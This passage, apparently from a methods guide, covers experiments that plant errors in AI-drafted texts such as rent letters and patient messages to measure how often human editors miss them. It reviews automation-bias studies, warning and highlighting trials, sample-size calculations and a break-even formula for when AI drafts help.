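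A single earlier failure by the aid cut the share of students who followed the wrong advice by more than three-quarters. It also kept checking higher over the long sessions. Students who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the information they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected it to make students more careless, and the students' trust did grow over the first three half-hour blocks. But with 22 students in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

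Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened all the information that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. An editing experiment that logs which pages of the file an officer opens will therefore overestimate how much the officer checked.

Other experiments with similar simulations support the same conclusion. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe two earlier ones in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. These participants had generally checked less, and this was more common among those who had never seen the aid fail.

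Whether people notice an error can also depend on when it appears in the session. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave people one automation failure in a 30-minute session. In two of the three versions of the task, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. In the third version, the timing made no difference.

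In the spacecraft simulation, students who accepted a wrong diagnosis found out, because the repair failed and the warning light stayed red. An officer who sends a letter with the wrong deadline gets no such feedback, so only the officers who catch the first planted error learn from it. They may become more careful while the others carry on as before, and the gap between the two groups could widen with every flawed letter.

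Researchers should report retention of planted errors by position, and should report the first error separately because participants see it before they have caught any. An average over all the errors mixes people who still trust the AI with people who have stopped trusting it, in proportions that depend on how many errors the team planted.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, shows how much a design can depend on these choices. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

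| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not prevent it. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether these made any difference, and the spacecraft result is a reason to doubt that they did. The wrong suggestions also came often enough that some radiologists may have become more suspicious, so a first wrong suggestion after months of good ones could have a larger effect.

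A smaller experiment from 2025 had a different result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment does not show that experts are immune to automation bias.

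### Rotating errors across drafts

An experiment on AI-assisted writing shows what can go wrong when each error has a fixed place. In summer 2025 Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task GPT-4o had produced a plan and then a draft based on the plan. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans and carried it through to the draft:

- Task 2, an analysis of product reviews, had a wrong step in its plan.
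- Task 4, a rewrite of meeting minutes, had a missing step.
- Task 5, a summary of a news article, had irrelevant steps.

Tasks 1 and 3 had no planted errors, so 60% of the tasks had them. Participants wrote feedback to the AI instead of editing the drafts, and the researchers counted a person as over-reliant if they accepted a plan or draft that contained an error.

The experiment tested questions meant to make people think before they accept the AI's work. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment only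 weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduces over-reliance.

A further analysis makes this result harder to interpret. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45), although its raw accuracy was the highest. The adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the raw ranking. Flawed tasks also got less accurate feedback than the other tasks in the raw figures, but more accurate feedback in the model. These reversals suggest that the model might have coded right and wrong answers the other way round, though someone would need to check this against the data.

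Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks, but the experiment could not have shown which errors people miss most, because each kind of error appeared in only one task. If people overlooked the missing step more often than the wrong one, the reason might be that missing steps are harder to notice, that meeting minutes are dull, or that the minutes always came later in the session. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that each task had a different type of error and make no claims about which type is harder to detect.

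Rotating the errors solves most of this problem. The researchers write all three kinds of error for all three texts and divide the participants at random into three groups:

| Group | Product reviews | Meeting minutes | News summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong step | Missing step | Irrelevant steps |
| B | Missing step | Irrelevant steps | Wrong step |
| C | Irrelevant steps | Wrong step | Missing step |

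Group A has the original arrangement. Suppose the kind of error makes no difference, but people miss 30% of errors in the product reviews, 50% in the minutes and 40% in the news summary. With group A alone, missing steps would seem much harder to catch than wrong steps (50% missed against 30%). Averaged over the three groups, the miss rate for each kind of error is 40%, which is correct.

Researchers also need to rotate or shuffle the order, so that no kind of error always comes first. Rotating the clean drafts helps too. With five texts and five groups, each text can be clean for two groups and contain a different kind of error for each of the other three. The researchers can then compare what people do to the same text with and without a planted error, which helps in counting false corrections, but they have to write and check 15 errors instead of three.

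### How much precision more errors buy

Planting many errors per person reduces the number of participants to pay for. However, 20 results from one person provide less information than one result from each of 20 people, because somebody who overlooks the first error is probably a hasty reader and more likely than average to overlook the next.

The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

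Here m is the number of planted errors each person faces, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same person. If ρ is 0, knowing that someone missed one error tells you nothing about the next. If ρ is 1, each person either catches everything or misses everything, and extra errors add no information. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. For n participants and a retention rate p, the 95% margin of error is then roughly:

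margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) × design effect ÷ (n × m)]

With 60 participants, a retention rate of 40% and a ρ of 0.2, planting six errors per participant gives 360 results. The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so these are equivalent to 180 independent results, and the margin of error is ±7.2 percentage points. Planting 20 errors per participant gives 1,200 results, but the design effect is 4.8, so they are equivalent to only 250 independent results, and the margin is ±6.1 points.

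| Participants | Errors each | Results | Design effect | Equivalent independent results | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | ±12.4 |
| 60 | 6 | 360 | 2.0 | 180 | ±7.2 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 4.8 | 250 | ±6.1 |
| 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 2.0 | 600 | ±3.9 |

More than tripling the number of errors narrows the margin of error by only about one point. Even with an unlimited number of errors, 60 participants could give no more information than 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 independent results, which is a margin of ±5.5 points. Collecting the same 1,200 results from 200 people would give a much smaller margin.

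Comparing two groups takes even more people. With 60 participants per group and six errors per participant, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ±10 percentage points.

The value of ρ comes from a pilot or earlier data and depends on the design. It will probably be higher if several errors share a draft, because an officer who skims the draft misses them all. It will also rise if careful officers become more careful after catching the first error. Both are reasons to spread the errors across more drafts.

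### Why the errors are a sample too

The calculation so far covers only the planted errors, but these usually stand in for a much larger set, such as all the serious mistakes an AI might make in rent letters. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that experiments need several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ. If a team tests omissions by deleting only the right to appeal, it can't tell whether its results apply to other omissions.

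Some errors are hard for nearly everyone to notice. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) distinguishes misses caused by bad luck from those caused by the scene or the target itself. A searcher who misses a target for the second reason would probably miss it again in the same image. Adding participants therefore can't correct for an unlucky choice of such errors to plant.

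Suppose that errors differ in how often people retain them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This figure is invented, but it is modest compared with the gap between 18% and 73% for the two kinds of error in the children's emergency department trial. If all 60 participants see the same six errors, the margin for the whole category of error grows from ±7 points to about ±17. If they all see the same 20 errors, it is about ±11. So planting 20 errors mainly helps the team learn about more errors, and it teaches them only slightly more about the people.

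The team can get this benefit without giving anyone 20 errors. It can write 60 different errors and give each participant a random six. Each error then reaches about six people, which is too few to say much about that error alone, but the margin for the category falls to between ±8 and ±9 points. (The analysis has to allow for differences between people and between errors at once, which mixed models can do.)

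The patient-message simulation had 20 physicians and four errors. If ρ was 0.2 there too, the choice of physicians alone gives its figure of 66.6% a margin of about ±13 points. The choice of errors adds more uncertainty, and four errors are too few to estimate how much.

### Keeping errors rare without losing precision

Experiments take a long time if errors are as rare as they are in practice. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the scribe pilot, a participant has to edit 120 drafts to encounter six, which takes ten hours at five minutes a draft. With errors in half of the drafts, encountering six takes one hour, which explains why experimenters plant so many. The prevalence was 22% in the patient-message simulation, 30% in the main part of the mammogram experiment and 60% in the writing tasks.

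One solution is to recruit more participants and give each of them a single error. Results from different people are independent, so 180 people with one error each are as informative as 60 people with six. At 5% prevalence, each person edits 20 drafts, which takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the total falls from 7,200 drafts to 3,600. This design also prevents one error from changing how a person treats the next. But the team has to find and train three times as many people, which may be impossible if they must be paediatricians. And with one error per person, the team can't tell whether someone who missed it was careless or unlucky.

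If participants are scarce, the team can start with a long run of clean drafts and put several errors near the end. Whether people leave the first error in then shows how they edit when they have no recent reason for suspicion, and the later errors show how they edit after catching one. The two results should be recorded separately. The clean drafts also let the researchers count false corrections and see whether people spend less time on each letter as the run goes on. Nobody knows how long the run needs to be. Dratsch and colleagues used ten cases, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between five and 20. Participants also should not be able to guess when the errors will come. In the spacecraft experiment, the researchers told everybody to expect five half-hour blocks, although the critical failure came after one block for some and after four for others.

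The most informative option is to assign participants at random to groups with different prevalences of error. Everyone edits 20 letters, and letter 18 contains the error to be scored, which the team draws at random from the same collection for every group. The other 19 letters contain no errors for one group, three for another and nine for a third, so the prevalence is 5%, 20% or 50%. Each participant contributes one result, so groups of equal size give equally precise estimates. This design could test Biro and colleagues' suggestion that a run of good drafts makes physicians less vigilant.

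Comparing the three groups would not separate the effect of frequent errors from the effect of having caught one, because people given nine errors are more likely to catch at least one. A fourth group could help, with one obvious error in letter 2 and no others until letter 18. If this group does as well as the group with nine errors, catching one error is enough to explain the difference.

A team can also use the results to estimate retention at a prevalence too low to test directly. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relationship between the gap in prevalence and the shift in the criterion, but most of their low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and none was below 1%. If an AI makes a dangerous error in one letter out of 1,000, extending a line through results at 5%, 20% and 50% gives little more than a guess about retention at that rate.

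## Should participants be warned about errors?

Participants learn how often an AI makes mistakes from the drafts they edit and from what the researchers tell them beforehand. A housing officer who knows that somebody has planted errors in the rent letters will read them differently from one who thinks a supervisor has already approved them. How much to tell participants depends on what the researchers want to find out.

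### Five levels of warning

| What the officers see or hear | What the retention rate then measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | How many errors get through when nobody mentions them |
| "AI can make mistakes. Please check this letter." | How many get through under the kind of notice that many AI products carry |
| "One in ten of these letters contains a serious mistake." | How well people check when they know the size of the risk |
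| "We have put errors into some of these letters." | How many errors people can find when they are hunting for them |
| Highlighting on suspect passages | How well people and the highlighting software work together |

Warning one group of participants that their drafts contain planted errors is useful, even though nobody gets such a warning at work, because it lets researchers separate two reasons for leaving an error in. If officers leave in 40% of the errors under the usual notice and 15% when warned, then 15 of the 40 points come from errors they cannot find even when they try, and the other 25 from not looking hard enough. Researchers should not reveal the number of errors, since an officer who expects four may stop looking after finding the fourth.

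Omitting a warning isn't neutral, because participants already have beliefs about AI. When Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. An unwarned group therefore shows how people behave with whatever suspicion they already had.

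Removing a notice can also mislead people. If officers see "AI can make mistakes" under every draft at work but not in the experiment, they may conclude that the researchers have checked these drafts. The experiment would then measure the retention rate under conditions that officers don't encounter at work.

### What participants guess, and what to tell them afterwards

Researchers can also warn people by accident. If the invitation is headed "Can you catch the AI's mistakes?", every officer has been warned, whichever group they end up in. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. They suggest what the researchers are looking for, and participants may act on them to be helpful or to look competent. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested several ways of making people more careful with AI advice. They acknowledge that participants may have become more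 cautious because they guessed that the study was about reliance on AI. Such caution would lower retention in every group and could hide the effect of a warning, because the unwarned group would already be cautious.

The usual remedy is incomplete disclosure. The invitation and consent form describe the task truthfully ("You will edit letters drafted with AI") but do not mention planted errors. Researchers can add to the form that they will explain the study's full purpose at the end, so that participants at least agree to some information being withheld. Ethics committees often accept this if the risk is small, the experiment would not work otherwise, and participants learn the truth afterwards.

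Deception goes further, because the researchers say something false, for instance that a supervisor has checked the letters. For *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told participants at Paderborn University and online that an AI would help them classify images. There was no AI, and the researchers made up the advice to control how often it was wrong. They excluded computer science students from the laboratory sessions because those students were less likely to believe the story. Participants gave informed consent to the terms of the experiment and the data processing, the university's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers explained its purpose at the end. An error-seeding experiment seldom needs a story like this, since a real AI can write the draft before the researchers add errors to it.

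At the debriefing, participants should learn which errors the researchers planted, what the correct versions were, and why nobody told them earlier. They should also be able to withdraw their data. The corrections matter because people can learn an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, gave participants AI advice that was always wrong about one kind of tissue sample, and then took the advice away. In one experiment, unwarned participants then misclassified 24% of those samples, compared with 6% among people who had never had the advice. The diseases in that study were fictitious, but a physician who accepts a wrong drug dose planted by researchers might remember it in the clinic.

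Before the debriefing, the researchers should ask what participants suspected. The questions should go from open to specific, because the last one gives the game away:

- What do you think this study was about?
- Did you notice anything unusual about the letters?
- Did you think that anyone had put errors in on purpose? If so, when did you start to think so?

Excluding every participant who was suspicious can bias the result. Suppose 100 officers each edit one letter with a planted error. Forty say they suspected something, and eight of them left the error in. Of the 60 who suspected nothing, 36 left it in. The retention rate is 44% for all 100 officers, but 60% without the suspicious ones. Many of the 40 will have become suspicious because they found the error, so excluding them removes the people who checked properly. Answers to the question about timing show which officers were suspicious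 before they opened the first letter. Those officers probably reacted to the invitation or the instructions, and the team can report results with and without them.

### Experiments with general warnings

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, give three answers to each general-knowledge question, one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. For example, its answers to what colour the sun is when viewed from space were white (correct), pale violet (subtle) and neon green (blatant). Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. For about half of them, every answer carried a notice that responses might contain inaccurate information.

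| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered people's belief in false answers without lowering their belief in correct ones, as a good warning should, but the differences were small, about a quarter of a point or less. Participants were also rating accuracy, which already prompted them to think about errors, and two-thirds of the answers were false. The warning made no reliable difference when participants could choose to "share" an answer, and no part of the study required them to correct anything.

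Peters and Scharlau got a less encouraging result with 131 people. Participants sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real photographs and AI-generated fakes, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice supposedly from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of images, and recovered to 90%. The researchers told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. That group followed wrong advice in 44.2% of cases, against 46.0% in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also gained slightly less from correct advice.

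Peters and Scharlau told both groups that the AI had done very well in a validation test but might still make some errors. Adding an appeal to scepticism to this mild notice made almost no difference, but that does not show that warnings are useless, since both groups had received one.

Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with a common design and did find benefits. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and mislabelled ten, all of which had a 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then judged the last 25 samples without the AI.

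In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong (rounded from the true rate of 16.7%), told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. While the AI was on, the three groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the samples the AI got wrong. The researchers conclude that organisations should stress the risk of error more than the accuracy. The order of the groups fits that advice, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence for giving a figure than for phrasing it as an error rate.

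In the second experiment, some participants received a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. They misclassified about 17% of the critical samples, compared with 30% for participants who received no warning. The third experiment used the same warning and almost the same procedure, but the rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, which was not a significant difference. Another group received the warning but no AI advice, and misclassified only 4%. The AI advice therefore did far more harm than the warning could undo, even though people could easily have seen that the advice was wrong.

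The warned and unwarned groups in these two experiments both read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, and the warned groups then read the caveat. The unwarned groups were therefore not quite a neutral baseline either, and some of the warning's benefit in the second experiment may come from offsetting that favorable claim about AI.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) came closest to studying how people edit real drafts. British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, received an AI-written version, edited it until it reflected their opinion, and chose which version they preferred. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing and again before choosing. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's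 version to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure.

These disclaimers were about the impression a text makes on readers, such as making the writer's politics seem more extreme, not about false statements. One version mentioned only effects that writers tend to like, such as clearer prose. The paragraphs also had no planted errors and no correct version, so a writer who left one unedited may have agreed with it. The experiment shows that people can click through two pop-ups and edit as little as before, but it doesn't show whether they would have missed an error such as a wrong deadline.

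*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial of ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The trial gave 186 medical students three cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses equally well. Whichever diagnosis a student chose, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their minds in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The paper's title is too confident, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Few students followed the AI even without the notice, which also left little room for the notice to reduce switching.

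Bo and colleagues tested their disclaimer, a sentence reminding people to verify the information, on two kinds of question. Participants answered by themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people whose own answer differed from the AI's switched to wrong advice 56% of the time without the disclaimer and 44% with it. They also followed good advice slightly more often (71% against 66%). Bo and colleagues combine the two figures in one ratio:

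appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, a significant improvement. It did not significantly improve the ratio when the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

### Why the results conflict

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) helps sort out these results by distinguishing scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can be sceptical without checking, or check and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. The review finds that general warnings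 have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers, and that descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail look more promising.

The conflict could come from the choice of outcome, the wording of the warning, or the task. The results line up as follows.

| Experiment | Could people check the AI's answer? | Outcome | Without warning → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Partly, from general knowledge | Belief in false answers (1 to 5) | 3.29 → 3.13 (subtle), 2.56 → 2.30 (blatant) |
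| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 (error rate) | Yes, by looking | Errors where the AI was wrong | 29% → 13% |
| Experiment 2 (general warning) | Yes, by looking | Same | 30% → 17% |
| Experiment 3 (general warning) | Yes, by looking | Same | 35% → 32% |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Yes, with effort | Switching to wrong advice | 56% → 44% |
| Peters and Scharlau | Often not | Agreeing with wrong advice | 46% → 44% (both groups knew of possible errors) |
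| Kıyak and colleagues | No, the cases were ambiguous | Switching diagnosis | 15.3% → 15.9% |
| Röttger and colleagues | No correct version existed | Editing the AI's text | 23.1%, no reliable change |

What the studies measured explains part of the pattern. It is easier to make people doubt a text than to make them act on that doubt. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. However, two studies, one by Vicente and Matute and the other by Bo and colleagues, measured decisions rather than beliefs and found improvements, so the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation.

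The wording of the warning explains the differences in results less well. A stated error rate and a general warning each helped in some experiments. Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments used the same general warning, task and outcome measure, but the gap was about 13 percentage points in the second and 3 points in the third.

The difference between the second and third experiments is probably due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a benefit from the warning of between 3 and 22 points in the second experiment, and anything from a 9-point harm to a 15-point benefit in the third. These ranges overlap widely, and pooling the two experiments gives a benefit of about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Both results may reflect the same moderate effect, which the samples were too small to measure precisely.

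Differences between the tasks fit the results best. Warnings tended to help where participants could work out the right answer from the material in front of them, as with the coloured cells and the logic questions. They did little where checking was hard or impossible. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right only about two-thirds of the time before they had any advice, so those who doubted the AI could not be sure what to answer instead. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results of a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways. An error-seeding experiment could test it. If it is right, a warning should reduce retention more when officers have the tenant's file open than when they have only the letter.

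The same experiment should count false corrections, since a warned officer may change things that were right. The evidence on this is mixed. Nahar and colleagues' participants continued to trust correct answers, and Vicente and Matute found no extra errors on the samples the AI got right. But Peters and Scharlau's sceptical group made slightly worse use of correct advice.

### Highlighting suspect passages

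Unlike the other warnings, highlighting shows people where to look. The best-known test with working professionals is a field experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 140 Accenture researchers had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw no highlighting, one saw likely errors and omissions marked, and one saw these plus passages marked as probably correct (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). Purple marked text that matched the prompt or information in databases, orange marked text that was possibly untrue, and a blue list below the draft showed what the AI had left out (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*).

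Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Marking only the likely errors and omissions gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Neither Chakraborty nor Stackpole gives the size of these effects, and both are close to the project. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Stackpole writes for MIT's business school. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* notes that Accenture also built the highlighting tool.

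Afterwards, all three groups agreed equally with the statement that they were now more aware of the types of errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. A simpler reading is that the highlighting helped participants with that text, but they learned nothing from it that they could use elsewhere. To test for overconfidence, the researchers would have had to ask participants how many errors they thought they had missed and compare the answers with the actual number.

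Highlighting has a risk that general notices lack. If the software marks some errors, people may assume that everything else is fine, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment seem to have done when the warning software stayed silent. Whether highlighting reduces retention overall therefore depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose officers leave in 40% of errors in plain letters. In highlighted letters, they leave in 20% of the marked errors and 60% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks 70% of the errors, overall retention is:

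(0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 60%) = 32%

If the software marks only 40% of the errors, retention rises to 44%, which is worse than with no highlighting. With these figures, the software has to mark half of the errors just to match the result without highlighting. An experiment that plants only marked errors would produce a retention rate of 20% and leave this problem undetected. Researchers should plant both marked and unmarked errors. They should also mark some correct passages, as real software does, to see whether officers "correct" those.

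Choosing which text to mark is difficult. Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting based on the probability GPT-4o gave each word or part of a word when generating it. They coloured text pink if this was below about 61% and red if it was below about 37%. But correct words can have low probabilities, as when either "rise" or "increase" would fit, and a wrong deadline can have a high one. On the logic questions, highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice people followed from 56% to 38%. It also seemed to reduce the share of good advice they followed, from 66% to 52%, though that drop was not statistically significant. People may have become warier of the AI in general rather than better at telling when it was wrong.

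Planted errors complicate the highlighting because the AI did not write them and so never gave them a probability. Researchers can either run the seeded draft through the highlighting software again or place the marks themselves, matching the rates at which the real software catches errors and raises false alarms.

A product can also combine highlighting with a general notice. The notice gives people a reason to check, and the highlighting shows them where. To measure what each contributes, an experiment needs four groups: notice only, highlighting only, both, and neither.

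### Copying the product's notice or randomising it

A housing office that wants to know how many errors reach its tenants has good reason to show participants the notice its officers already see, with the same wording, size and position. Vicente and Matute showed their general warning on a separate screen, and Röttger and colleagues made writers click to acknowledge theirs, but a line of grey text under a chat window may have less effect than either. Showing everyone the same notice also means the whole sample contributes to a single estimate.

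An experiment in which every participant sees the same notice cannot show whether the notice has any effect. Its result may also stop applying when the vendor changes the wording. Vendors have reason to change it, because the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes but responded well to requests to double-check the results. People may not check more after reading a phrase they like, and only random assignment can show whether they do.

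Randomising the warning requires a large sample because the effects are modest. The earlier margin of ±10 percentage points for comparing two groups of 60 is larger than the 9-point benefit in Vicente and Matute's pooled results, and reducing it to ±5 points takes 480 officers. If all 120 officers see the product's notice instead, the margin on their retention rate is about ±5 points.

A team with few participants should usually keep the product's notice for everyone and not try to measure its effect. If it has enough participants for a second group, it will probably learn more by telling that group about the planted errors than by removing the notice. The difference between the groups is likely to be larger, so easier to detect, and it shows how much better officers could do if they looked harder. A team with several hundred participants, or one advising a vendor on what notice to use, should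 randomise the notice as well. Each officer should be in only one group, because officers who have read a warning will remember it.

An officer who has seen the product's notice under a thousand letters may no longer read it, but even an exact copy is new to participants who have never used the product. For this reason, Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new users and in short interactions. Recruiting officers who already use the product partly solves this problem. The researchers can also record how long each officer has used the product and check whether the notice affects those who have seen it most less than it affects the others.

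## What is a fair from-scratch comparison?

A housing office cannot decide from a retention rate whether to use AI drafts at all, because officers who leave half of the planted errors in their letters might make just as many mistakes when they write without a draft. The patient-message simulation could not test this because every message came with a draft.

The comparison group writes from scratch without seeing an AI draft, so its members cannot retain a planted error. The researchers therefore need a measure that works with and without a draft. The simplest is the average number of errors in the finished text, whatever their origin.

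### Three arms

Suppose a team assigns officers at random to write a rent letter from the tenant's file, to edit a clean draft of it, or to edit a seeded draft. Everyone has the same file, and the scorers do not know which arm a letter came from. If E is the average number of errors per finished letter, the arms give three differences:

| Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| E_scratch − E_clean | Errors that a sound draft prevents |
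| E_seeded − E_clean | Errors that a flaw in the draft adds |
| E_seeded − E_scratch | Errors that a flawed draft adds compared with no draft |

A fair comparison needs seeded drafts, clean drafts and a from-scratch arm. If the team compares only seeded drafts with writing from scratch, the AI looks worse than it is, because no product on sale makes a serious error in every draft. Using only clean drafts makes the AI look better than it is. Without a from-scratch arm, the team can measure how much damage a flaw does but not whether drafts help.

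*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. Whether such advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

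If an AI makes a serious error in a share q of its drafts, the letters that officers produce with its help will contain, on average:

q × E_seeded + (1 − q) × E_clean

Drafting stops paying when this equals the number of errors that officers make by themselves. Calling that share q* and rearranging gives:

E_scratch = q* × E_seeded + (1 − q*) × E_clean

E_scratch − E_clean = q* × (E_seeded − E_clean)

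q* = (E_scratch − E_clean) ÷ (E_seeded − E_clean)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that letters average 0.40 errors when officers write from scratch, 0.15 when they edit a clean draft and 0.90 when they edit a seeded one. A clean draft then prevents 0.25 errors and a flaw adds 0.75, so q*, the share of flawed drafts at which the two methods break even, is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third. If the AI gets one letter in ten seriously wrong, the average with drafts is 0.225 errors, well below 0.40. If it gets half of them wrong, the average is 0.525, and the officers would make fewer errors writing from scratch.

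The formula gives a share between 0 and 1 only if the from-scratch figure lies between the figures for clean and seeded drafts. If officers make no more errors from scratch than with a clean draft, drafts never improve accuracy. If they make more errors from scratch than with a seeded draft, even an AI that always errs would help them.

The break-even point also shows how much a change in the retention rate matters. If each seeded draft contains one planted error, and planting it changes nothing else, then E_seeded − E_clean equals the retention rate, here 75%. A checklist that cut retention to 50% would raise q* from a third to a half, so the office could tolerate a less reliable AI. In practice, E_seeded − E_clean may differ slightly from the retention rate, because finding the planted error can change how an officer treats the rest of the letter.

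People probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an experiment with errors in half of its drafts may give a q* that is too high. If retention in ordinary work were 90% instead of 75%, the break-even share would fall to 28%. The formula also counts a misspelt name and a missing right to appeal equally, unless the researchers put severity weights into all three averages. Finally, it leaves out time, and an office might accept slightly more minor errors if letters took a third as long.

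The estimate is also imprecise, because it is a ratio of two differences. With 100 letters in each arm and errors that occur independently, the 95% margin on the estimate of one third is about ±20 percentage points. Reducing the margin to ±5 points takes 1,600 letters per arm. About 70% of the variance comes from the from-scratch arm, so a team with extra officers would gain the most precision by assigning them to that arm.

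### The writer who never states the dose

If researchers count only false statements, they favor replies that say little, and people writing from scratch tend to say less. For example, a physician who answers a patient's message with "Keep taking your tablets and call me on Monday" cannot get the dose wrong, while an AI draft that names the drug, the dose and the timetable could get any of them wrong.

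Edited AI drafts can be much longer than text people write from scratch. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston answered invented messages from cancer patients in 2023. They first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4, then the leading model. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160.

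The content changed as well. The physicians' own replies more often told the patient to come in or said what the physician would do next. The drafts more often explained the illness, gave advice on self-care and said what to do if things got worse. The edited replies resembled the drafts, not the replies the same physicians wrote alone. Two physicians answering the same message also agreed far more about what to include when they had a draft. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

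To compare the safety of a 34-word reply with that of a 160-word one, researchers need a fixed list of facts that every text must contain. They can then score each fact, in every arm, as correct, wrong or missing. For the rent letter, the list might be the old rent, the new rent, the date of the increase, the right to appeal and the deadline. Counting false statements doesn't work for texts of such different lengths. Dividing the count by the number of words doesn't help either, because padding a letter with true but useless sentences would lower its error rate.

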